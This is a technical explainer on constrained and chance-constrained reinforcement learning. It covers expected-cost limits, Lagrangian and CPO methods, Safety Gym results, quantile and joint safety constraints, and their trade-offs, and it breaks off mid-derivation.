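# Chance-constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning: keeping costs within a limit with high probability

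## Rewards, costs and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, and sets a limit on it. Usually the limit applies to the average cost over many runs, so single runs may exceed it. Chance-constrained and risk-averse methods limit how often single runs exceed it, or by how much. They build on the methods used to limit average cost and change only some parts of them.

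### A robot, a goal and some hazards

Suppose, for example, that a small robot has to reach a marked goal on a flat floor and should stay out of certain circles, called hazards. At each time step $t$ the robot observes the *state* $s_t$ (its position and speed, and the locations of the goal and the hazards) and picks an *action* $a_t$, such as turning or driving forward. It then receives a *reward* $r_t$ for progress towards the goal and a *cost* $c_t$, which is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. The robot picks actions according to its *policy* $\pi$, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. One run, of say 1,000 steps, is an *episode*. The *episode cost* $C$ is the total cost of the run, here the number of steps spent in hazards, and the designer sets a *budget* $d$ for it, say 25. Because the policy and the environment both involve chance,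 $C$ varies between episodes even when the policy stays the same.

Many algorithms *discount* rewards and costs, multiplying those at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less and the sum stays finite however long the episode. The discounted cost of an episode therefore depends on when the costs occur. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and a robot spends 25 steps in a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step. If those are its first 25 steps, the discounted cost is about 22. If they begin at step 500, it is about 0.15. A designer who wants to limit the undiscounted cost has to convert that limit into a discounted one. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies it by $(1-\gamma^T)/((1-\gamma)T)$, where $T$ is the length of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 1000$, this turns a limit of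 25 into 2.5. The formula assumes that cost builds up evenly, which Yang concedes is not strictly correct, since the early steps often bring no cost.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) has one or more cost functions as well, each with its own budget. With a single cost, the problem is

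$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The condition on the right is the *expected-cost constraint*. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. About half of the methods they list use it.

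Subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward is an alternative to a constraint, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward by running in a wide circle and incurred cost by leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and when it was 5 the robot avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety, whereas a cost budget sets the desired level directly. They acknowledge that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a badly written one yields an agent that is unsafe even though it stays within its budget.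 They reply that people can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with reward functions, and they conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over from task to task better than a reward does.

In the late 1950s, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, working in operations research, developed chance-constrained programming, in which a planner makes decisions before knowing some random quantity, such as demand, and requires the constraints to hold with at least a chosen probability. Constrained Markov decision processes developed separately in control theory. Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which became the standard reference on them, deals mainly with limits on expected costs. Later researchers combined the two approaches by limiting the probability that the total cost of a decision process exceeds a threshold. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement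 Learning*, by Liu, Halev and Liu, cites a 2006 paper by Peter Geibel for this kind of constraint.

### Why expected costs are convenient

Let $x_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$ be the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Then

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $x_\pi$, and so are the conditions under which numbers $x(s,a) \ge 0$ are the visit frequencies of some policy. For every state $s'$, the discounted frequency of visits must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arrivals, $\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a)$, where $\mu$ is the starting distribution. With finitely many states and known probabilities, the problem is therefore a linear program that standard software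 can solve, and the solution gives the policy $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, treat undiscounted totals over an unlimited horizon. Under technical conditions, they prove that the linear program has the same optimal value as the control problem, and that if the program has an optimal solution, a randomised policy that applies the same rule at every step is optimal.

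Randomising can increase the reward the robot earns within a limit on average cost. Suppose the robot has two routes, a short one through a hazard with reward 10 and cost 50, and a long one with reward 6 and cost 0. If the budget is 25 and the robot must always take the same route, it has to take the long one and earns 6. If it tosses a fair coin to choose the route in each episode, it earns 8 on average at an average cost of exactly 25. This solves the constrained problem, although half of the episodes cost twice the budget.

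Real tasks have far too many states for a linear program, but two further properties survive. Expected cost obeys the same *Bellman equation* as expected reward. If $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, then

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

because an expected sum splits into what comes now and what comes later. (The probability that the sum exceeds $d$ does not split in this way.) The other property is the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise expected reward. Its usual estimate, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give it, is the average over sampled steps of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)$. Here $A$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which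 an action does better than the policy's average in that state. Put the cost advantage $A_c$ in place of the reward advantage $A_r$ and the same formula gives the gradient of expected cost. And since expectations add up, the gradient of "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost" needs only $A_r - \lambda A_c$, provided that reward and cost share a discount factor.

### The Lagrangian method: putting a price on cost

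The most common way to solve the constrained problem uses exactly this additivity. It introduces a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on cost, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and replaces the constrained problem by

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

If a policy breaks the constraint, the bracket is positive and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the whole expression as low as one likes, so no such policy can be the maximum. If a policy meets the constraint, the worst price is one that leaves the reward as it is. The maximum is then the best policy within the budget. In practice the algorithm repeats three steps:

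1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average cost $\hat J_c$.
2. Improve the policy by a few gradient steps, treating $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
3. Update the price: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test tasks, explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that level.

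In the two-route example, the short route is worth $10 - 50\lambda$ at multiplier $\lambda$ and the long one is worth 6, so the short route is better until $\lambda$ reaches 0.08. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero, $\eta = 0.001$, and the robot always switches fully to the better route. It first takes the short route, which exceeds the budget by 25 and raises $\lambda$ by 0.025 each round. After four rounds $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the robot takes the long route. This is 25 under budget, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.075 and the robot returns to the short route. From then on it alternates, with an average cost of exactly 25, but every second policy breaks the constraint. At $\lambda = 0.08$ the Lagrangian expression equals 8 for either route, which is also the value of the linear program's solution, the coin toss. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman proves that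 the linear program and its dual, the problem of finding the right multipliers, agree in this way under appropriate conditions. His result covers all policies, but a neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them.

Neural policies change more gradually than this robot, but the penalty weight still lags behind the cost. Achiam and colleagues point out that this method guarantees that the policy satisfies the constraint only at convergence. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could. Starting with a very high weight of 1,000 kept two simpler tasks within the limit but could reduce reward substantially. Liu and colleagues also list sensitivity to the initial weight and the step size as weaknesses of the method.

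### Critics and the basic algorithms

Most of these algorithms train two kinds of network: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward or cost. Constrained methods train one critic for reward and another for cost. To train the cost critic, the algorithm compares its estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ with the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference. An ordinary cost critic estimates only the expected future cost, while a *distributional critic* estimates the whole distribution, for instance by learning the cost levels that 10%, 50% and 90% of possible continuations stay below.

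Algorithms also differ in which data they can learn from. *On-policy* methods learn only from episodes that the current policy produced, so they need new episodes for nearly every update. *Off-policy* methods store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, which requires much less interaction with the environment but makes training harder to stabilize.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, is on-policy. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far from its old value in a single update, typically outside 0.8 to 1.2 times that value, so it can make several passes over the same batch without badly degrading the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, is off-policy. It adds to the reward a bonus for randomness in the policy (its entropy),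 so that the agent keeps exploring. Either algorithm can be used with a Lagrange multiplier. Yang describes a version of SAC that updates the multiplier using the cost critic's average over states in the replay buffer, not the measured cost of whole episodes, so an error in the critic directly affects the multiplier.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the on-policy method of Achiam and colleagues, works out a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting an old one. Each update maximises an estimate of reward subject to two conditions: an estimate of expected cost must stay within $d$, and the new policy must stay within a "trust region" around the old one, a distance $\delta$ measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. The authors prove that the expected discounted cost after an update is at most

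$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the factor in front of $A_{\max}$ is 1,400, so an $A_{\max}$ of only 0.1 allows an excess of 140, when a cost of 0 or 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 at that discount. The case for CPO therefore rests on experiments. In those of 2017 it held cost near the limit throughout training, with help in most tasks from an extra cost term that charged the robot for the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

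### Safety Gym

Most later experiments use Safety Gym, a suite that Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI, and the robot among hazards is one of its tasks. Its three robots are Point, which moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can have one of three tasks: reaching a series of goals (Goal), pressing the right buttons (Button) or pushing a box to a target (Push). Besides hazards, the floor may hold fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". Level 1 has some of these obstacles and level 2 is dense with them. The three robots, three tasks and two levels make 18 constrained environments. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The layout changes at random in every episode, and each unsafe step incurs a cost of 1, whatever the obstacle. The benchmark constrains the expected *undiscounted*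 cost of an episode.

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments, with three random seeds each. The algorithms included PPO, its forerunner TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), and a Lagrangian version of each. The results below are scaled so that unconstrained PPO equals 1. "Excess" is how far the average episode cost exceeds the budget, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

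| Algorithm | Reward | Excess | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO left more than half of the excess cost in place, while the simpler Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. This surprised the team because it reversed the 2017 finding. However, the Lagrangian methods gave up two thirds or more of the reward. Their success also applies only to averages, because the excess compares the mean episode cost with the budget and does not count the episodes that went over it.

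## Average limits and probability limits

A two-step task can show how often a policy can break its budget while its average cost stays within the limit. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) use one in *WCSAC* to explain why they constrain something other than the average. At each step the agent either moves, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays put, which brings neither. The budget for the episode is 1.95, and there is no discounting.

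If the agent moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its average cost is 1.8, within the limit of 1.95. But it moves twice in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes, and those episodes cost 2, which exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues point out that checking each action would not catch this. After the agent chooses to move at the first step, its expected total cost is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, still below the limit, so that choice would pass the check even with a perfectly accurate cost critic.

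The average limit allows more. An agent that moves with probability 0.975 has an average cost of exactly 1.95, and it breaks the budget in 0.975², or about 95%, of episodes. Any policy that moves twice in a share $q$ of episodes has an average reward of at most $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$, so earning 1.95, as this agent does, requires $q$ to be at least 0.95. Every optimal solution of the expected-cost problem therefore breaks the budget in at least 95% of episodes.

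The example is contrived. Nobody would set a budget of 1.95 for costs that come in whole units, and each violation exceeds it by only 0.05. In the earlier example of the robot with two routes, violations were rarer (half of the episodes), but the cost of each was twice the budget. A short inequality shows how frequent or how large violations can be under an average limit.

### Markov's inequality

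Suppose that the episode cost $C$ is never negative. Then for any level $x > 0$,

$$\Pr(C \ge x) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{x}.$$

This holds because episodes that cost at least $x$ contribute at least $x \Pr(C \ge x)$ to the average, and the others contribute at least zero.

If $x = d$ and a policy's average cost is at most $d$, the right-hand side can be as large as 1, so the inequality may not restrict the probability at all. A better proof could not lower this bound, because a cost $C$ that is slightly above $d$ almost always and zero otherwise can still average $d$. In the two-step task, for example, the agent could move twice in 97.5% of episodes and not at all in the rest. The inequality is more useful for larger $x$, where it loosely limits how often very large overruns can occur. With an average limit of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can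 cost 1,000 or more.

Now suppose the designer requires the average cost to be at most $\varepsilon d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable probability of exceeding $d$. Markov's inequality then guarantees that $\Pr(C > d) \le \varepsilon$. This needs no new algorithm. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the designer divides the budget by 20 and uses any method that keeps the average cost within the reduced budget.

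However, the tightened limit excludes many good policies. A robot with a budget of 25 hazard steps would have to average at most 1.25. A policy that spent exactly 20 steps in hazards in every episode would never break the budget, but the tightened limit forbids it. In the two-step task, where reward equals cost, the tightened limit caps the agent's average reward at 0.0975. A policy that moves twice in 5% of episodes and exactly once in the others also breaks the budget in only 5% of episodes, but it earns an average of 1.05, more than ten times as much.

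The loss can be far smaller than that. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, measured it on a simulated 14-node power grid, where the agent charges and discharges a battery and incurs costs when transmission lines are overloaded. They allowed the discounted cost to exceed 0.3 with probability 0.15, so the Markov version limits the average to 0.045. The best deterministic policy under the probability limit earned 4.464, and the best mixture of policies under the tightened average limit earned 4.455, about 0.2% less.

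Data made more of a difference. Both learners had to allow for errors in their estimates of how the grid behaves. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the learner that worked directly with the probability found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials. The learner that worked with the average found none at any sample size tested, up to 10,000, presumably because such a low limit leaves little room for a margin of error.

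### The chance constraint and the quantile

The direct alternative is to limit the probability itself. A policy $\pi$ satisfies the *chance constraint* with budget $d$ and tail probability $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C > d) \le \varepsilon .$$

With $d = 25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, in the long run at most one episode in twenty may cost more than 25. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a violation an "outage" and compare it to a lost packet in a telecommunication system, where engineers want to control the loss rate.

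They work with an equivalent condition on a quantile. The $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of the cost, also called the value-at-risk, is the smallest level that at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of episodes stays at or below:

$$q_{1-\varepsilon} = \inf\{x : \Pr(C \le x) \ge 1 - \varepsilon\}.$$

The chance constraint $\Pr(C > d) \le \varepsilon$ holds exactly when $q_{1-\varepsilon} \le d$. Suppose first that the chance constraint holds. Then $\Pr(C \le d) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, so $d$ belongs to the set of levels $x$ with $\Pr(C \le x) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. Since $q_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the smallest level in that set, $q_{1-\varepsilon} \le d$. Conversely, suppose $q_{1-\varepsilon} \le d$. Because $\Pr(C \le x)$ is nondecreasing and right-continuous in $x$, the set contains its lowest point, so $\Pr(C \le q_{1-\varepsilon}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. Then $\Pr(C \le d) \ge \Pr(C \le q_{1-\varepsilon})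 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, so the chance constraint holds.

The equivalence is useful because a quantile is measured in units of cost, so an algorithm can compare it with the budget to measure how far the policy is from compliance. It also shows how much the constraint differs from a limit on the mean. Jung and colleagues illustrate this difference with a car that can take two paths to its goal, one with a lower average cost but a longer tail. Suppose the path with the lower average costs 2 on 90% of trips and 20 on the other 10%, while the second path costs 5 or 7 with equal probability.

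| | Average cost | 0.95-quantile | Share of trips costing over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 3.8 | 20 | 10% |
| Second path | 6 | 7 | 0% |

The first path is better by mean cost, but the second is better by quantile. If a cost above 10 is a catastrophe, the designer wants the second path, but no limit on average cost can single it out, because any limit loose enough to allow the second path also allows the first. A limit of 5 allows only the first path, which is the dangerous one.

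Discounting matters more for probability limits than for average limits. Jung and colleagues constrain the discounted cost, but a designer may well care about the undiscounted cost, and an episode can exceed one limit without exceeding the other. With the earlier limits of 25 undiscounted and 2.5 discounted, a robot that spends only its first 25 steps in a hazard exceeds only the discounted limit. If it instead spends 100 steps there starting at step 500, its undiscounted cost is four times the limit, but its discounted cost is only about 0.4. Errors of this kind may roughly cancel in an average, but each one misclassifies an episode when violations are counted.

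### What a probability limit ignores

The chance constraint has its own weakness, since it does not account for the size of a violation. Let $d = 25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and compare two policies that each incur a nonzero cost with probability 0.04, where that cost is 26 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Both satisfy the constraint, and both have a 0.95-quantile of zero. But the second policy has an average cost of 40, so it would fail an expected-cost constraint with the same budget. A probability limit is not simply a stricter average limit, because either can hold while the other fails. A limit on the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, does distinguish these two policies.

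Whether this is a defect depends on the application. Jung and colleagues argue that an insurance company should look at the average of the bad cases because its premiums have to cover them, whereas a developer of driverless cars needs to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident. Limiting only the probability is reasonable if all violations are about equally bad. But accidents range from scraped bumpers to pedestrian deaths, and a developer who counted them all alike would ignore how severe they are.

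A probability limit is also sensitive near its boundary. If the probability of the 1,000-cost episodes rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the quantile jumps from zero to 1,000, while the average rises only from 40 to 60. If many episodes cost just under 25, a small error in a model of the environment can raise their costs above 25 and make an acceptable policy unacceptable. Lu and Yi give this as one reason chance constraints are harder to learn than expected-cost constraints.

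### Charging for the violation itself

There is nevertheless an exact way to write the chance constraint as an expected-cost constraint. Let $\mathbf{1}\{C > d\}$ be 1 if the episode breaks its budget and 0 if it does not. Its average is the probability of a violation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C > d\}\big] = 1 \cdot \Pr(C > d) + 0 \cdot \Pr(C \le d) = \Pr(C > d).$$

So the designer can replace the original cost with a cost of 1 when the running total first passes $d$, and 0 at every other time. The new total is 0 or 1, and the new budget is $\varepsilon$. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) includes this conversion in a general scheme for risk constraints. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) applies the new cost at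 the end of the planning period instead, to limit the probability that a structure exceeds a given life-cycle cost. If the original costs are never negative, both timings give the same total, because the running total can't fall back to $d$ or below after passing it.

The new cost must not be discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 would count as less than 0.01, so a policy could meet the limit by exceeding its budget late in the episode.

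Some tasks need no conversion. If the only cost is 1 for a collision, and a collision ends the episode, then the average cost per episode is the probability of a collision. An expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0.05 then limits that probability to 5%, which is the chance constraint the developer of a driverless car would want. Averages are misleading when costs vary in size or when many small ones add up.

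After the conversion, the Lagrangian method works as before, with the share of violations in the place of average cost and $\varepsilon$ in the place of $d$. One condition is that the agent's state must include the running total, because the charge depends on it. The linear program over visit frequencies fails without this addition, as the two-step task shows. Suppose the state records only the time step, and consider three ways of using a coin:

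- One toss decides whether the agent moves at both steps or at neither. It breaks the budget in 50% of episodes.
- A separate toss at each step decides whether the agent moves. It breaks the budget in 25% of episodes.
- One toss decides at which of the two steps the agent moves. It never breaks the budget.

In all three cases the agent moves with probability one half at each step, so the visit frequencies, the average reward and the average cost are identical. The probability of a violation cannot be calculated from those frequencies.

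### Learning from rare failures

The conversion is exact, but it replaces the many small costs in an episode with a single 0 or 1, which is nearly always 0 under a good policy. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the algorithm estimates the share of violations from batches of 20 episodes. A policy that exceeds its budget 10% of the time, twice as often as permitted, will still produce no violations in about one batch in eight. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a policy exactly at the limit produces one violation in 1,000 episodes on average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for tasks where most episodes incur some cost but few exceed the budget. In such tasks, estimates based on the indicator depend on a few rare violations, whereas estimates of the mean and variance can use much more of the batch.

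The policy gradient has the same weakness. In its basic form, the gradient of the violation probability is

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(C > d) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{C > d\} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Episodes within the budget contribute zero to the constraint's estimated gradient, so a cost of 24 is treated the same as a cost of 0. In an episode that breaks the budget, every action gets the same weight, including those that had nothing to do with the violation. A standard remedy for expected costs is to weight each action only by the costs that follow it, but Montenegro and colleagues have no such step-by-step estimator for the chance constraint. They also warn that their convergence proof, which covers expected costs, may not carry over to other risk measures. If a batch contains no violations, the estimated gradient is zero, and nothing stops the policy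 from drifting towards more reward until violations appear. The agent therefore has to break the budget to learn to stay within it, which may be acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a real robot.

Experience supports this, at least in part. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes a simulated vehicle that gets its safety signal only at the end of the episode. This can make learning slow or even unstable, so training started from the safest policy and moved gradually towards a lower-cost one. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026), which studies agents that divide their work between cheap and expensive language models, advises against training directly on a hard budget because the objective jumps at the boundary and the gradients there have high variance.

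In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) directly compared rewards for training language models to complete tasks within a stated budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. One reward subtracted a learned penalty whenever the agent exceeded the budget by any amount. Another combined such a penalty with one that grew with the size of the excess. For each budget, they measured how far the percentage of tasks solved within it fell below that of the best method. This shortfall averaged 7.46 percentage points with the learned penalty alone and 2.92 with the combination.

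Part of the explanation is that the training method compares eight attempts at the same task with one another. If all eight go over budget, the penalty lowers every score equally and cancels out. But the size of the overspend cannot fully explain the result, because a third reward ignored it and fell short by only 3.33 points. That reward gave no credit for tasks solved over budget. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per method.

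A more detailed signal usually matches the probability limit less exactly. For the related requirement that an agent never enter an unsafe state, *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) penalizes every unsafe state in the episode, which gives the learner more information than a single pass or fail. But an episode with ten unsafe steps then counts ten times as much as an episode with one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes of a similar penalty that limiting its expected total is sufficient for the probability limit but not equivalent to it, so some acceptable policies are ruled out.

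### When an average is the right limit

An average limit is appropriate when costs add up across episodes and only the total matters, as with motor wear, electricity bills and fees for a paid service. Suppose each episode wears a motor by 25 units on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Single episodes will often exceed 25 units, but over 1,000 independent episodes the total wear has a mean of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,600, or 6% of the mean. A chance constraint on each episode would give up reward to prevent overruns that other episodes offset.

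An average limit is the wrong choice when lower use at other times cannot make up for an overrun. Energy use can call for either kind of limit. The owner of a fleet of electric cars who pays a monthly bill cares about average consumption per trip. But a car on the road, as in an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), must use less energy before the next charging station than its battery holds, and charge left over from yesterday's trip does not help if the battery runs out today. The same applies to a language-model agent with a budget for each request. The company that runs it may care about total spending, but Lamb and colleagues observe that a limit on the average can be met even when individual requests frequently exceed their budgets.

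They also point out that if one constraint covers requests with different budgets, an agent can overspend the tight ones and compensate on the generous ones, so they set a separate limit on the probability of overspending for each budget. Within a budget, though, that probability is still an average over tasks. A robot that fails every time in one floor layout out of twenty and never in the others satisfies a chance constraint with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

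Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint based on how much safety the task requires, and add that stricter constraints usually reduce reward. This advice is sound but incomplete, because a designer also has to consider who suffers the consequences of a bad episode and whether a good episode can make up for them.

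## Staying within a safe set for a whole episode

A budget on total cost suits tasks that can absorb small amounts of harm. For a drone flying among obstacles, the first collision may end the flight, so its designer would rather divide the states into safe and unsafe ones and require the drone to stay in the safe set for the whole episode. A robot that spends 20 steps in hazards would meet a budget of 25 but violate this requirement.

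If every unsafe step costs 1, without discounting, then staying in the safe set means keeping the total cost within a budget of zero. Conversely, a designer can turn any budget $d$ into a safe set by adding the running total cost to the state and counting a state as safe while that total is at most $d$.

### Per-step, joint and almost-sure safety

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the safe set and let the episode run from step 0 to step $T$. The *joint constraint* sets one probability for the whole episode:

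$$\Pr(s_t \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for every } t = 0, \dots, T) \ge 1 - \varepsilon .$$

A *per-step constraint* limits the risk at each time separately, so that $\Pr(s_t \notin \mathcal{S}) \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$. *Almost-sure safety* means that the agent stays in the safe set with probability 1, which implies the joint constraint for any $\varepsilon$. The joint constraint implies the per-step constraint with the same $\varepsilon$, because the probability of being unsafe at a particular step is at most the probability of being unsafe at any point in the episode. The reverse implications do not hold in general, but a per-step risk of exactly zero does give almost-sure safety. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues also list an almost-sure limit on total cost, which the method Sauté RL uses.

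Per-step and joint safety can differ greatly over long episodes. If a robot faces an independent risk of 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, the probability that it gets through all of them is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so about 63% of episodes contain at least one failure. Without independence, the same per-step risk allows anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of episodes to fail. The rate is 0.1% if all the unsafe steps occur in episodes that are unsafe throughout, and 100% if every episode contains exactly one unsafe step, at a uniformly random time.

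The *union bound* gives a guarantee that needs no independence:

$$\Pr(s_t \notin \mathcal{S} \text{ for some } t) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Pr(s_t \notin \mathcal{S}) .$$

To guarantee a 5% limit over 1,000 steps in this way, the designer must keep the risk at each step to 0.05/1,000, or 0.005%. This is only slightly stricter than necessary if failures are independent, since the true probability of a failed episode is then 4.9%. It is much stricter than necessary if unsafe steps come in runs. When a robot that enters a hazard stays there for 50 steps, the sum counts each failure 50 times, so only 0.1% of episodes may fail.

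| Constraint, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps | Largest share of episodes that may fail |
|---|---|
| Risk of at most 5% at each step | 100% |
| Joint constraint | 5% |
| Risks that sum to at most 5% | 5%, or 0.1% if each failure lasts 50 steps |
| Almost-sure safety | 0% |

Wachi and colleagues call the joint constraint quite challenging to solve directly, and their table of methods has only four entries for it. They note that most earlier work relies on approximations such as the union bound or on strong assumptions such as known, linear dynamics.

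### What the approximation costs in reward

The sum of the per-step risks is the expected number of unsafe steps, $\mathbb{E}[N]$. A limit on it is therefore an ordinary expected-cost constraint. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, place the joint constraint between two limits of this kind:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(N \ge 1) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[N] \le \varepsilon\,(T+1).$$

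The first step is the union bound, and the second holds because a failed episode has at most $T+1$ unsafe steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an episode of 1,000 steps, the two outer limits are 0.05 and 50 unsafe steps per episode on average, a factor of 1,000 apart.

Now let $J_{\text{joint}}$ be the best reward under the joint constraint and $J_{\text{sum}}$ the best reward under $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues prove that

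$$J_{\text{sum}} \;\le\; J_{\text{joint}} \;\le\; J_{\text{sum}} + \lambda\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the problem with the summed limit, expressed as a price on the share of unsafe steps. The left inequality follows because every policy that meets the summed limit also meets the joint one. For the right inequality, they loosen the summed limit until it admits every policy that the joint constraint admits, and show that this can raise the reward by at most $\lambda$ times the loosening. The proof assumes that the network can represent any policy whatever.

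They present these bounds as evidence that the joint constraint gives a better trade-off between reward and safety. The bounds show only that it is never worse and limit how much better it can be, and that limit may be far too high. Suppose a short route brings a reward of 10 and 20 unsafe steps out of 1,000, and a long route brings 6 and no unsafe steps. Under the joint constraint with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the robot can take the short route in 5% of episodes and earn 6.2 on average. Under the summed limit, it can do so in only 0.25% of episodes and earn 6.01. Each unsafe step is worth 0.2 in reward, which makes $\lambda$ equal to 200. The upper bound on average reward then comes to 16, although the robot could earn only 10 even with no constraint.

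### A gradient for the probability of staying safe

To train a policy on the joint constraint itself, an algorithm needs the gradient of the safety probability. The derivation starts from the probability of a whole episode $\tau$,

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

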